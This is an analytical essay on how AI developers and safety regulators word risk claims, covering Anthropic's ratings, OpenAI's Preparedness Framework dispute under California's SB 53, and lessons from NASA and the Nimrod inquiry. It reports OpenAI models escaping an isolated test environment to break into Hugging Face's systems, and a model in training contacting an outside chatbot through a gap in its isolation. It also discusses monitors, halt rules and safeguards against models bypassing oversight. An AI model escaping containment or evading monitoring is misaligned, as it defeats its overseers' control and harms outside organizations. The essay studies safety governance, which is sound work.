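That concession matters here because a company has a strong reason to loosely word a promise it can't revise later. Freedom to revise weakens that reason, but it also makes a precise promise less binding, because the company can change the number when it becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky's approach accepts the risk of less binding promises in order to reduce the incentive to write vague ones.

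Although the rating rose, Anthropic did not broadly slow its development after August, according to Axios. It had no plans to release its strongest internal model, "Model 2", but it told Axios that this was one of many experimental versions it had never intended to release. If a company does the same things at "low" as at "very low", its staff have little reason to argue over which rating is right, and outsiders can't tell from its behaviour where one rating ends and the other begins.

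### The same questions for another company

That summer, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because, as Axios put it, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a threshold in OpenAI's framework. Anthropic's ratings describe how large a risk is, whereas this statement describes what the evidence fails to show. It leaves the burden of proof with the developer, as a safety case does. It is also easy to overturn, since a convincing demonstration that Astra lacked those capabilities would be enough. But its precision depends on how clearly the framework defines "critical", and OpenAI has already faced a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex about how to read the framework.

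| Determination | Exact words | Defined? | What would falsify it? | Who reviewed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 | "very low, but not fully negligible" | Only as not "a significant risk" | No finding named in the summary | An internal team and METR |
| Anthropic, February 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" | Only as not "a significant risk" | Unclear, even after the January break-in | An internal team and METR |
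| Anthropic, February 2026: automated research | "very low" | No probability in the summary | Nothing definite, though a model that automated a whole field would count heavily against it | METR |
| Anthropic, April 2026: misalignment of Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" | Only the ranking | Evidence that an earlier model was riskier | An internal team, with outside reviewers to follow |
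| Anthropic, August 2026: misalignment | "low" | Not strictly, according to Mowshowitz | Unclear | METR, and a Claude model |
| Anthropic, August 2026: speed-up of research | "not yet by a factor of 2" | Yes, against the pace before AI helped | A speed-up of 2 or more | METR |
| OpenAI, August 2026: Astra's cyber capabilities | Could not "rule out" critical capabilities (Axios's wording) | By the threshold in OpenAI's framework | A demonstration that Astra lacked them | Axios names no reviewer |

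The two clearest entries, the speed-up and the statement about Astra, both concern what a model or a company can do, and tests can provide fairly direct evidence of that. The vaguest entries concern the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, which nobody can reliably measure. This suggests that real difficulty explains much of the vagueness, as Goemans and colleagues argued when they declined to set numerical thresholds. It can't explain all of it, because Anthropic could have stated what range of probabilities it meant by "very low", however wide, or named a few discoveries that would change the rating, without measuring anything new.

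The table contains nothing from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so it can't show whether their conclusions are clearer or vaguer than Anthropic's. Google DeepMind has used at least one loose term, "basic situational awareness", which Barrett and colleagues criticized. Anthropic has also exposed itself to more criticism by publishing more. Mowshowitz began his review by thanking the company for disclosing alarming details it could have kept to itself, and a developer that published only a sentence would have given him far less to criticize.

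An outside assessor can reduce this imbalance by examining several companies in the same way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. xAI did not take part. METR assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents that the companies were using internally, over the same four weeks for each company. When one assessor applies the same terms to all four companies, "low" at least comes from the same author each time, and readers can ask that author what it means.

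## What happens when a developer's own safety wording becomes law?

A developer that ignored its own frontier safety framework used to risk mainly criticism. California changed this with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The law requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish but lets them write those frameworks themselves, so a company can limit its legal duty by wording its commitments loosely.

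### What SB 53 requires

The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has used or plans to use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and that had revenue above $500 million the previous year. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires it to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Broadly, this is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

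The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards and managing the risks of using its own models internally. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, and whether the company is following its framework. It makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The exception covers only statements, so a company that broke its framework by an honest mistake could use it to defend having said that it complied, but not to defend the breach itself.

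California's attorney general enforces SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, so bad publicity could easily hurt more than the fine.

### Why would a developer write its own duties loosely?

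British offshore operators also have to follow safety cases they wrote themselves, but HSE must accept a platform's safety case before the platform can operate. No Californian official has to accept a developer's framework, so a vague word like "promptly" doesn't have to pass even a quick review.

Suppose a developer could write either "outside experts will test every new model for at least four weeks before release" or "we consult outside experts where appropriate". If a rival's launch later leaves time for only three weeks of testing, the company would be in breach of the first sentence, even if three weeks was plenty. The second would cause it no legal trouble, because an opponent would struggle to show that it was false, as with puffery in investors' lawsuits.

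California lawmakers gave developers more reason to keep their safety wording vague. The July 2025 version of the bill, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized it, would have required developers to describe their testing and safeguards "in specific detail". The committee also proposed yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether companies followed their own protocols. The final law dropped that phrase and the audits but added a duty to "comply with" the framework. The law therefore requires less detail but binds companies more tightly to whatever detail they give.

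The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from that September, explains that lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The committee lists simpler disclosure requirements and the loss of the audits among the changes. The analysis also notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. Lawmakers could be exact when they wrote a duty themselves, as with the requirement that a developer report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

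Other parts of the law favour precision, or at least make evasion harder. A true but vague statement can still mislead readers by leaving something out, as Boeing's press release did. A company that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can still loosen or withdraw a promise, but it has to do so openly, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its commitments to pause.

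The law protects certain employees who report violations, and they may know how the company's staff understood a sentence. A company that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted text for five years. Investigators could then make the kind of comparison that METR made possible for Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2". But none of these provisions sets a minimum level of precision.

### One table, two readings

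The first public dispute came about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, that it lacked "definitive evidence" of High capability but could not rule it out. It made the cautious choice and treated the model as High. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three sets of tests required for a High rating. In one of them it completed 80 per cent of simulated network attacks, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor. But OpenAI does not consider passing all three sufficient for the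 rating, and the model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's separate test of multi-stage attacks.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this choice triggered another duty, which OpenAI had not met. The dispute turns on a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has one column for risks and another for safeguards:

| What the table contains for High cyber capability | If the safeguards always apply (Midas Project) | If they apply only with autonomy (OpenAI) |
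|---|---|---|
| Risk column: "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can bypass monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control over other risks | This is one reason for the safeguards | This limits when the safeguards apply |
| Safeguard column: "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when staff use the model on a large scale | OpenAI needed them for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI did not need them, because the model lacked that autonomy |

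Long-range autonomy means a model can carry out a series of actions long enough to cause severe harm without a person directing it. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the rest of the framework. The safeguard column is headed "risk-specific", and elsewhere OpenAI says it chooses safeguards by first asking how a risk could arise. By that approach, a model without autonomy doesn't need a safeguard against a risk that requires autonomy.

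The other reading fits the table better. OpenAI attached conditions in the safeguard column, requiring protection against misuse "for external deployment" and protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use. If it had wanted autonomy to be a condition too, that was the obvious place to put it. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI might make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have made that claim in a safeguards report, with evidence, instead of using it to argue that no report was needed.

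*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, whose complaints about Anthropic came up earlier, as writing, "It doesn't look ambiguous to me." Calvin is general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, so he had an interest in seeing the law enforced. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post by someone with no stake in the dispute, lists misalignment safeguards among the measures that High cyber capability triggers, but adds "probably". The wording therefore favours the Midas Project but doesn't settle the matter.

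### Who has to prove what?

The two readings require very different evidence to show a breach. On the Midas Project's reading, a critic need only show that OpenAI treated a model as High and let staff use it widely without the required safeguards. OpenAI conceded part of this in the system card, where it wrote that its monitoring of internal use came too late to prevent harm in the way such safeguards should. On OpenAI's reading, a critic must also show that the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for that. It relied instead on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its experts' judgement.

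OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. It assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not properly measure it. The assumption about autonomy may have been correct, but OpenAI's own testers thought the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

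Under SB 53, an ambiguous sentence can help a company by making a breach harder to prove and its claim of compliance easier to defend as reasonable. OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance". If a court found the Midas Project's reading slightly better, OpenAI could have broken its framework and still made that statement lawfully.

OpenAI wrote the table in April 2025, five months before SB 53 was signed, so fear of the law can hardly explain its wording, and there is no good reason to call that wording strategic ambiguity. The ambiguity helped OpenAI later, when it had to decide what the sentence meant. OpenAI could have revised the framework before the release and published its reasons. Instead, it explained its intended meaning in a note, which avoided having to concede that it was changing a rule.

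In February the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan (2026) returned to the dispute in July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* and reported no ruling or penalty. Nobody with legal authority has publicly decided which reading is right.

### A looser document for the regulators

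On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document and named it as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework would remain the basis for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The new document would cover the legal requirements.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines its highest level of cyber capability in almost the same words as the older framework, but attaches much less to it:

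| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cyber level | "Critical" | "Tier 3", with a nearly identical definition |
| What follows at that level | OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards | No halt. OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
| Misalignment safeguards one level down | Required for large-scale internal use | None specified for that tier |
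| Outside experts | OpenAI will use outside testers if it thinks a release warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |

A company that never consulted an outside expert would comply with the last promise. The new document also repeats a phrase that Barrett and colleagues criticized in Google DeepMind's safety case. One of its tiers for loss of control refers to "basic situational awareness", and a higher tier refers to "nuanced" situational awareness.

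OpenAI kept its firmer promises in one document and named a newer, looser one for the law, as one would expect if legal risk made companies write loosely. But this doesn't prove that legal risk was the cause, and OpenAI gave another reason. It said it needed a single text for both Californian and European rules, which use their own definitions of a covered model and a catastrophic risk. The newer document is also broader in places, covering harmful manipulation, which the older framework leaves out.

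The change may matter in court. In February Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding, and in July she described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. The law could still apply if OpenAI misleadingly claimed to be following the framework, because that could count as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. But the attorney general would find it harder to argue that breaking one of the framework's promises was itself a violation.

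### Had a model reached "Critical"?

That question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought at least one of the models had probably reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development.

A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

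Johnston thought the models qualified on "a plain reading", but he accepted that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI could argue that, to qualify, the models had to exploit the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. A break-in at one company also can't show what a model could do to "many" systems. The critics have a better case under the second definition, because one attack might satisfy it. But OpenAI could still deny that the attack was new or that the target was hardened.

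OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had met the standard. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if this incident did not cross it.

The incident also revived the February dispute. The models had reportedly worked for days without direction, so Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. OpenAI had earlier argued that its model lacked autonomy, but that defence would be much harder to make for these models.

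OpenAI soon applied the Critical label to a different model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that its forthcoming model Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, after further tests, the company believed that Astra did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* called Astra the first model the company had designated Critical, so the models involved in July had not received that label.

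Whether OpenAI then halted development depends on how one reads another phrase. It had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, but it let some work on Astra continue under stricter security. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards. OpenAI decides what is adequate, so it can end a halt by finishing its own written specification. Letting OpenAI decide may be sensible, because nobody outside the company knows its systems as well, but it makes the promise to halt weaker than it sounds.

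### OpenAI asks for more law and works towards safety cases

Three days after the August announcement, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for "potential serious incidents" during training and testing. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity while models are under development.

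If California agreed, the state would write these duties, so developers could not choose wording that suited them. But neither change would make companies' frameworks clearer. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of an AI company, said the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the rules might still be needed. OpenAI also called for mandatory national requirements in September, as *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) explained. National rules could displace California's, because SB 53 would not apply if Congress overrode state AI laws.

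On 28 September OpenAI wrote that it should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubted it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

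OpenAI adopted safety cases in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short.

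OpenAI defines a safety case as an argument "about risk", whereas the Military Aviation Authority asks for a case that an air system "is safe". An author at OpenAI could therefore conclude that the risk is too high and still have done the task, which answers part of Leveson's objection. But the definition doesn't include a level of risk at which OpenAI would stop. Unless the company states one, a reader can't tell whether the evidence failed to meet the standard or OpenAI changed the standard.

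OpenAI was much more exact about its equipment. It says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which anyone with access could check with a stopwatch, like the valve's ten seconds. In August it had also set a time limit for its staff. If an alert suggested that a model had probably crossed a critical security boundary, they had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. Otherwise, they were expected to pause the activity.

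On 20 September, a model in training contacted an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took 2.5 hours to stop the job. The alert may not have been serious enough for the 30-minute rule to apply, but outsiders can ask OpenAI about the delay because it published both the rule and the time staff took.

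### What New York and the EU ask developers to state

A state can also set the standard itself, but that doesn't guarantee precision. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have banned the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm. The state, rather than developers, would have chosen the wording, but someone would still have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

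New York was considering its own law when California acted, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Like SB 53, the act requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks but leaves most of the wording to them.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for something closer to a testable claim. To meet it, OpenAI commits in its Frontier Governance Framework to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". It must also update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training or a serious incident, has seriously undermined that justification.

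A developer could still choose loose conditions, and OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the ones it records. But a specific condition would have helped in February. OpenAI could have written, for example, that its case for GPT-5.3-Codex would fail if the model completed a two-day simulated attack without human direction. The Midas Project could then have asked for the test result, and the position of a phrase in a table would have mattered much less.

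## What would make precise claims easier to state and evasive ones easier to spot?

Requiring a number doesn't guarantee an honest claim, because a company can pick a wrong number as easily as a vague word. NASA's managers gave a wrong number for the space shuttle. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers.

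### Numbers can mislead too

Feynman noted that if the risk of losing a shuttle were 1 in 100,000 per flight, as NASA's managers claimed, NASA could launch one every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. *Challenger* broke apart on the shuttle program's 25th flight. If the risk per flight is p, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 1 − (1 − p)^25, which is about 0.025 per cent on the managers' figure and 22 per cent on the engineers' figure of 1 in 100.

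The managers may have mistaken a goal for a finding. NASA officials had argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, recalls a similar question from the 1980s, when the reliability researcher Bev Littlewood asked how Airbus had turned a requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight, into a claimed fact.

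More careful analysts would also have been wrong. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports a NASA estimate, made with decades of hindsight, that the first shuttle flight had a 1 in 12 chance of killing its crew. Even the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about eight. By the time of *Challenger*, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted, because analysts can only add up the dangers they know about. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) shows that the risk had barely fallen over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes.

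NASA's risk figures had erred in the other direction, towards pessimism, during the Apollo moon programme. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021) reports that one analysis gave Apollo a less than 5 per cent chance of success. NASA's Administrator felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and ended numerical risk assessment, and Apollo then succeeded. Jones argues that the shuttle's designers, working without such figures, accepted dangers they could have calculated, such as having no way for the crew to escape. He calls the Administrator's choice the ultimate cause of the shuttle disasters, which is a lot to attribute to one decision. If his account is right, the Administrator avoided figures both because he doubted their accuracy and because he feared the public's reaction.

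The defence of loose wording is therefore sound but limited. A careful analysis would have understated the risk about fivefold, while the managers understated it several thousandfold. The managers' figure was specific enough for a single accident to discredit it. A claim that the success rate was "very close to 1.0" could still be defended after the same accident, because 24 successes in 25 flights is 0.96.

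### Knowledge that might turn out to be wrong

*Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) describes safety claims as fallible knowledge. Someone with good evidence, gathered by a reliable process, can know that a system is safe enough and still turn out to be mistaken. On this view, authors who write vaguely because they can't be certain may be asking too much of themselves, since they don't need certainty to state a limit.

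Kaas and Habli also separate two questions that "acceptably safe" combines. It is a value judgement whether a lift's cables should be a hundred or a thousand times stronger than the load requires, but a matter of fact whether they are that strong. If a claim states the required level of safety separately, readers who disagree can tell which question they are arguing about.

The philosopher Paul Grice's four rules of conversation offer a way to judge how well someone communicates a safety claim. Speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, say nothing they believe to be false or lack evidence for, keep to what is relevant, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity. NASA broke the rule about evidence with its 1 in 100,000 figure, while calling a system "acceptably safe" breaks the rule about ambiguity and often tells the reader too little. An author who follows all four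 rules will claim no more than the evidence supports, and won't use gaps in the evidence as an excuse to say less than the reader needs.

But Grice assumed that speaker and listener were cooperating, and a company seeking approval may not be. One of Kaas and Habli's examples shows how vague an answer the rules can allow. A patient asks how a doctor can be sure that an AI system will know when to remove a breathing tube. The doctor is "confident" that the system will predict correctly and says that it only assists. Kaas and Habli consider this answer enough for a patient without technical training, although it contains no error rate.

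### Signs that separate evasion from uncertainty

An evasive author and an uncertain one can write the same sentence, so readers have to look at its context. A sign of evasion is useful if it appears much more often when an author is evading than when an author is honestly uncertain.

One sign of evasion is that the company's own files contain a more precise estimate than its public claim. If the files give a figure and the public claim uses only an adjective, uncertainty can't fully explain the wording, because a company that didn't know the answer would have no figure to withhold. The company may still have an innocent reason, such as distrust of the figure or a need to protect trade secrets.

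Wording that loosens as the evidence gets worse is also suspicious. After a bad result, an honest author raises the estimate of risk or widens its range, but keeps the same definition of failure. Feynman found NASA doing the opposite with the turbine blades in the shuttle's engine pumps. NASA had apparently begun with an FAA rule that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the time to be certified. The FAA counted a cracked blade as a failure. When cracks appeared, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest ones. Later it was argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

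NASA officials treated the rubber seals that doomed *Challenger* similarly. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded one seal to a third of the depth at which it would fail. Officials called this "a safety factor of three", though the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all. Feynman concluded that people under schedule pressure changed the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments". He accepted one of those arguments as possibly correct, that inspectors could catch cracked blades before they broke, but nobody knew whether cracks always grew slowly enough for that.

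Readers can also check whether the author said, before the results came in, what finding would prove the claim wrong. Someone who is unsure of a risk can usually still say what would change their mind, so failing to do so can be a sign of evasion. It is a weaker sign when the hazard is entirely new, because the author may not know which warning signs to expect.

The last sign of an evasive claim is that managers had already committed to a decision before the claim was made. Nobody then needed the claim to be precise, and a precise claim could only have caused trouble. But an early commitment can also be innocent, because some decisions are easy.

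Suppose the oil company's draft safety case says in March that its gas valve closes within ten seconds. In a May test, the valve takes fourteen. In June, the final version says the valve closes "promptly enough to limit a release". An investigator later opens the files.

| Sign | What the investigator finds | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sharper internal estimate | A June spreadsheet with an average closing time of 12.8 seconds | The engineers distrusted the timer |
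| Wording loosened as evidence worsened | The ten-second limit disappeared two weeks after the slow test | Someone had already calculated that fourteen seconds was harmless |
| No falsifying finding | The final version says nothing about how slow is too slow | No accepted standard exists for this layout of pipes |
| Decision already fixed | A contract to start production on 1 July | The contract allowed for delays |

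Several signs together are stronger evidence of evasion than one, but they don't prove it. If one loose claim in ten is evasive and each sign is three times as common among evasive claims as among honest ones, one sign would raise the probability of evasion from 10 to 25 per cent, two would raise it to 50 per cent, and all four to 90 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is too high because the signs are not independent. An honest team in a hurry might drop the old limit, forget to set a new one and have a fixed start date, all because of the same deadline. A calculation that predates the rewording and shows that fourteen seconds was harmless could outweigh several of the signs.

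A reader with only the final version could see that it didn't specify what finding would prove the claim false, but would need the March draft to see that the wording had become looser. The other two signs are in files that companies rarely publish.

### Haddon-Cave's "Risk Case"

Haddon-Cave hoped that the name "Risk Case" would make authors concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He proposed that Risk Cases be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. He also wanted the people who fly and maintain an aircraft to have a major role in writing its case.

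An author could report a serious danger and still have completed the task, as under OpenAI's definition of a safety case. Aircrew also have a stronger interest in an accurate answer than a consultant does, because they will be on board.

But none of the six principles requires a testable claim, and a succinct document might leave out the limits that make a claim testable. Haddon-Cave defined a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). An author asked for "confirmation" still knows which answer is wanted, and "reasonable" needs a definition. He also passed on a more useful suggestion from the York engineers John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that a safety case should identify the areas where more work is needed. Such a list might have exposed how much work BAE had left undone on the Nimrod.

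The British government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in Haddon-Cave's Review but rejected the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014). He had also recommended that the authority take over ownership of the cases, but it audits them instead, according to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*. That was probably wise, since a regulator that owned a safety case would have to review its own claims.

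### Giving someone the job of attacking the claim

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose that authors record every "defeater" (a reason to doubt the argument), then answer it, fix the problem or knowingly accept the remaining doubt. They also suggest a countercase, which argues that the top-level claim is false. A separate team could write the countercase, which would need only one strong defeater to succeed.

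A countercase gives somebody credit for finding a fault. It also exposes vague wording early, as does Leveson's proposal that certifiers try to show that a system is unsafe.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe is

(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c)),

where P(e|c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and P(e|¬c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is near zero for weak evidence and near one for strong evidence. In the invented figures about programmers who skip a check, a yes to the vague question scores only 0.03, because (1 − 0.95)/(1 + 0.95) is about 0.03. Failing to think of an exception scores 0.54. No one can calculate the measure for "acceptably safe" without first deciding what its opposite would look like.

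For example, the claim that a system "passed N tests" could also be true of an unreliable system that failed many others along the way. A more precise claim is that the system passed N tests in succession and that nobody observed any other failures.

NASA had something close to a countercase team for the shuttle's flight software. An independent group with what Feynman called an "adversary attitude" to the programmers tested their work as a customer would. The group had found unexpected errors only about six times, and NASA treated each one as serious. Feynman saw none of the gradual self-deception he had found with the engines and seals. Managers had recently suggested cutting the tests as unnecessary, which is a constant risk for any team that finds few errors when the work it checks is good.

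A countercase team can also fail by attacking claims that nobody has made, and authors can avoid resolving an awkward defeater by labelling it a "residual doubt". In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet evaluated countercases in practice. They also warned against relying on confidence figures, because other researchers had examined 12 ways of calculating them and found that all could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby have since proposed their own method in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2026). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* found that such figures were hard to produce for an AI system, but that trying to produce them could improve the safety case.

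### A second claim to fall back on

A company that admits its main claim might be wrong usually weakens its case. Strigini shows how a backup claim could reverse that. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an airliner's risk of an accident is at most 1 in 10 million per flight. If that claim is wrong, the risk could be as high as 1 in 100. A passenger who knows nothing else should allow for a risk of

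0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the claim is wrong. Tightening the headline figure to 1 in a billion would make no practical difference.

Suppose the company can also show that, even if its main claim is wrong, the risk is no worse than 1 in 10,000. If this backup claim is certain, the overall figure falls to about 1 in 100,000. If the backup claim has a 95 per cent chance of holding, and the risk is 1 in 100 if it fails, the overall figure is still about 1 in 17,000. This modest second claim lowers the overall figure far more than a stronger main claim would.

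Without a backup, confidence has to come from experience, which takes time. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers a system with an 80 per cent chance of meeting an accident limit of 1 in 100,000 per use. The system would need 1,000 uses without an accident before a cautious assessor could believe that the risk was even as low as 1 in 10,000 per use.

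A backup claim fails if it depends on the same mistake as the main claim, or on another unnoticed one. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) cites the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of an accepted claim that proved wrong. A backup claim that pilots would quickly correct a software fault would have helped little there, since one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond. The 90 per cent is also a guess unless somebody has studied how often accepted claims turn out to be false, as the paper recommends.

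### Who sets the limit?

When a regulator sets the risk limit, its reviewers don't have to invent one for each case, and the company can't choose a convenient word instead. The Military Aviation Authority treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A senior officer, the "operating duty holder", must also personally declare that every risk is at least tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Flying stops if the officer withdraws the declaration. Under this rule, "tolerably safe" is no longer enough by itself, and the officer can't assume that somebody else has checked.

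But the two limits are a thousandfold apart, and between them people must still argue over what is "reasonably practicable". The upper limit is also hard to test. If deaths were independent, ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 person-years without a death. Aircraft accidents kill whole crews at once, as the Nimrod fire did, so the test would take longer.

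A limit also needs someone outside the organization to enforce it. NASA could abandon the FAA's rule about cracked blades because it was certifying its own engines.

### Who sees the evidence?

Outside reviewers with access to unpublished files can look for signs of evasion that the public can't see. A company that knows someone will compare its public wording with its internal estimates has less to gain from letting them differ. METR's review of Anthropic's unpublished speed-up estimate worked this way.

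Giving reviewers access doesn't guarantee a good review. Haddon-Cave found that military auditors, like those on the railways, tended to check process instead of substance. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that outside reviewers usually arrive near the end of a project, when changes cost most. A reviewer who needs the company's permission to return also has a reason to soften their criticism.

Regulators can avoid some of this by hearing from engineers directly. After the Nimrod inquiry, the Ministry of Defence gave engineers responsible for airworthiness a line to the regulator that bypassed their own commanders, and the MAA External Audit Panel found that they could use it. Such a line might have helped NASA, where Feynman thought that managers either wanted to protect their funding or sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. But the regulator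 needs enough staff to respond, and the panel found that the new one had never been fully staffed.

### Making candour less costly

Fear of juries gives companies a reason to leave out risk figures, and Viscusi's results with mock jurors partly support that fear. A legislature could bar lawyers from using an honest risk estimate to seek punitive damages, while still letting them use test results and any failure to act on those results. An engineer could then write "one fuel fire per million flying hours" without worrying that lawyers would use the figure that way.

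If risk estimates couldn't be used as evidence in lawsuits, companies would be tempted to label every embarrassing document a risk estimate. Victims might then struggle to prove what a company knew, since internal files have been some of the best evidence against companies such as General Motors. Narrow protection would reduce this problem, but companies would still fear the reactions of investors and newspapers.

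The Ministry of Defence has tried to make staff more open about errors through a "Just Culture" programme, which the MAA External Audit Panel described as still in progress. The programme concerns how an employer treats its staff and offers no protection in court, so it is weak evidence that legal protection would make written estimates more candid.

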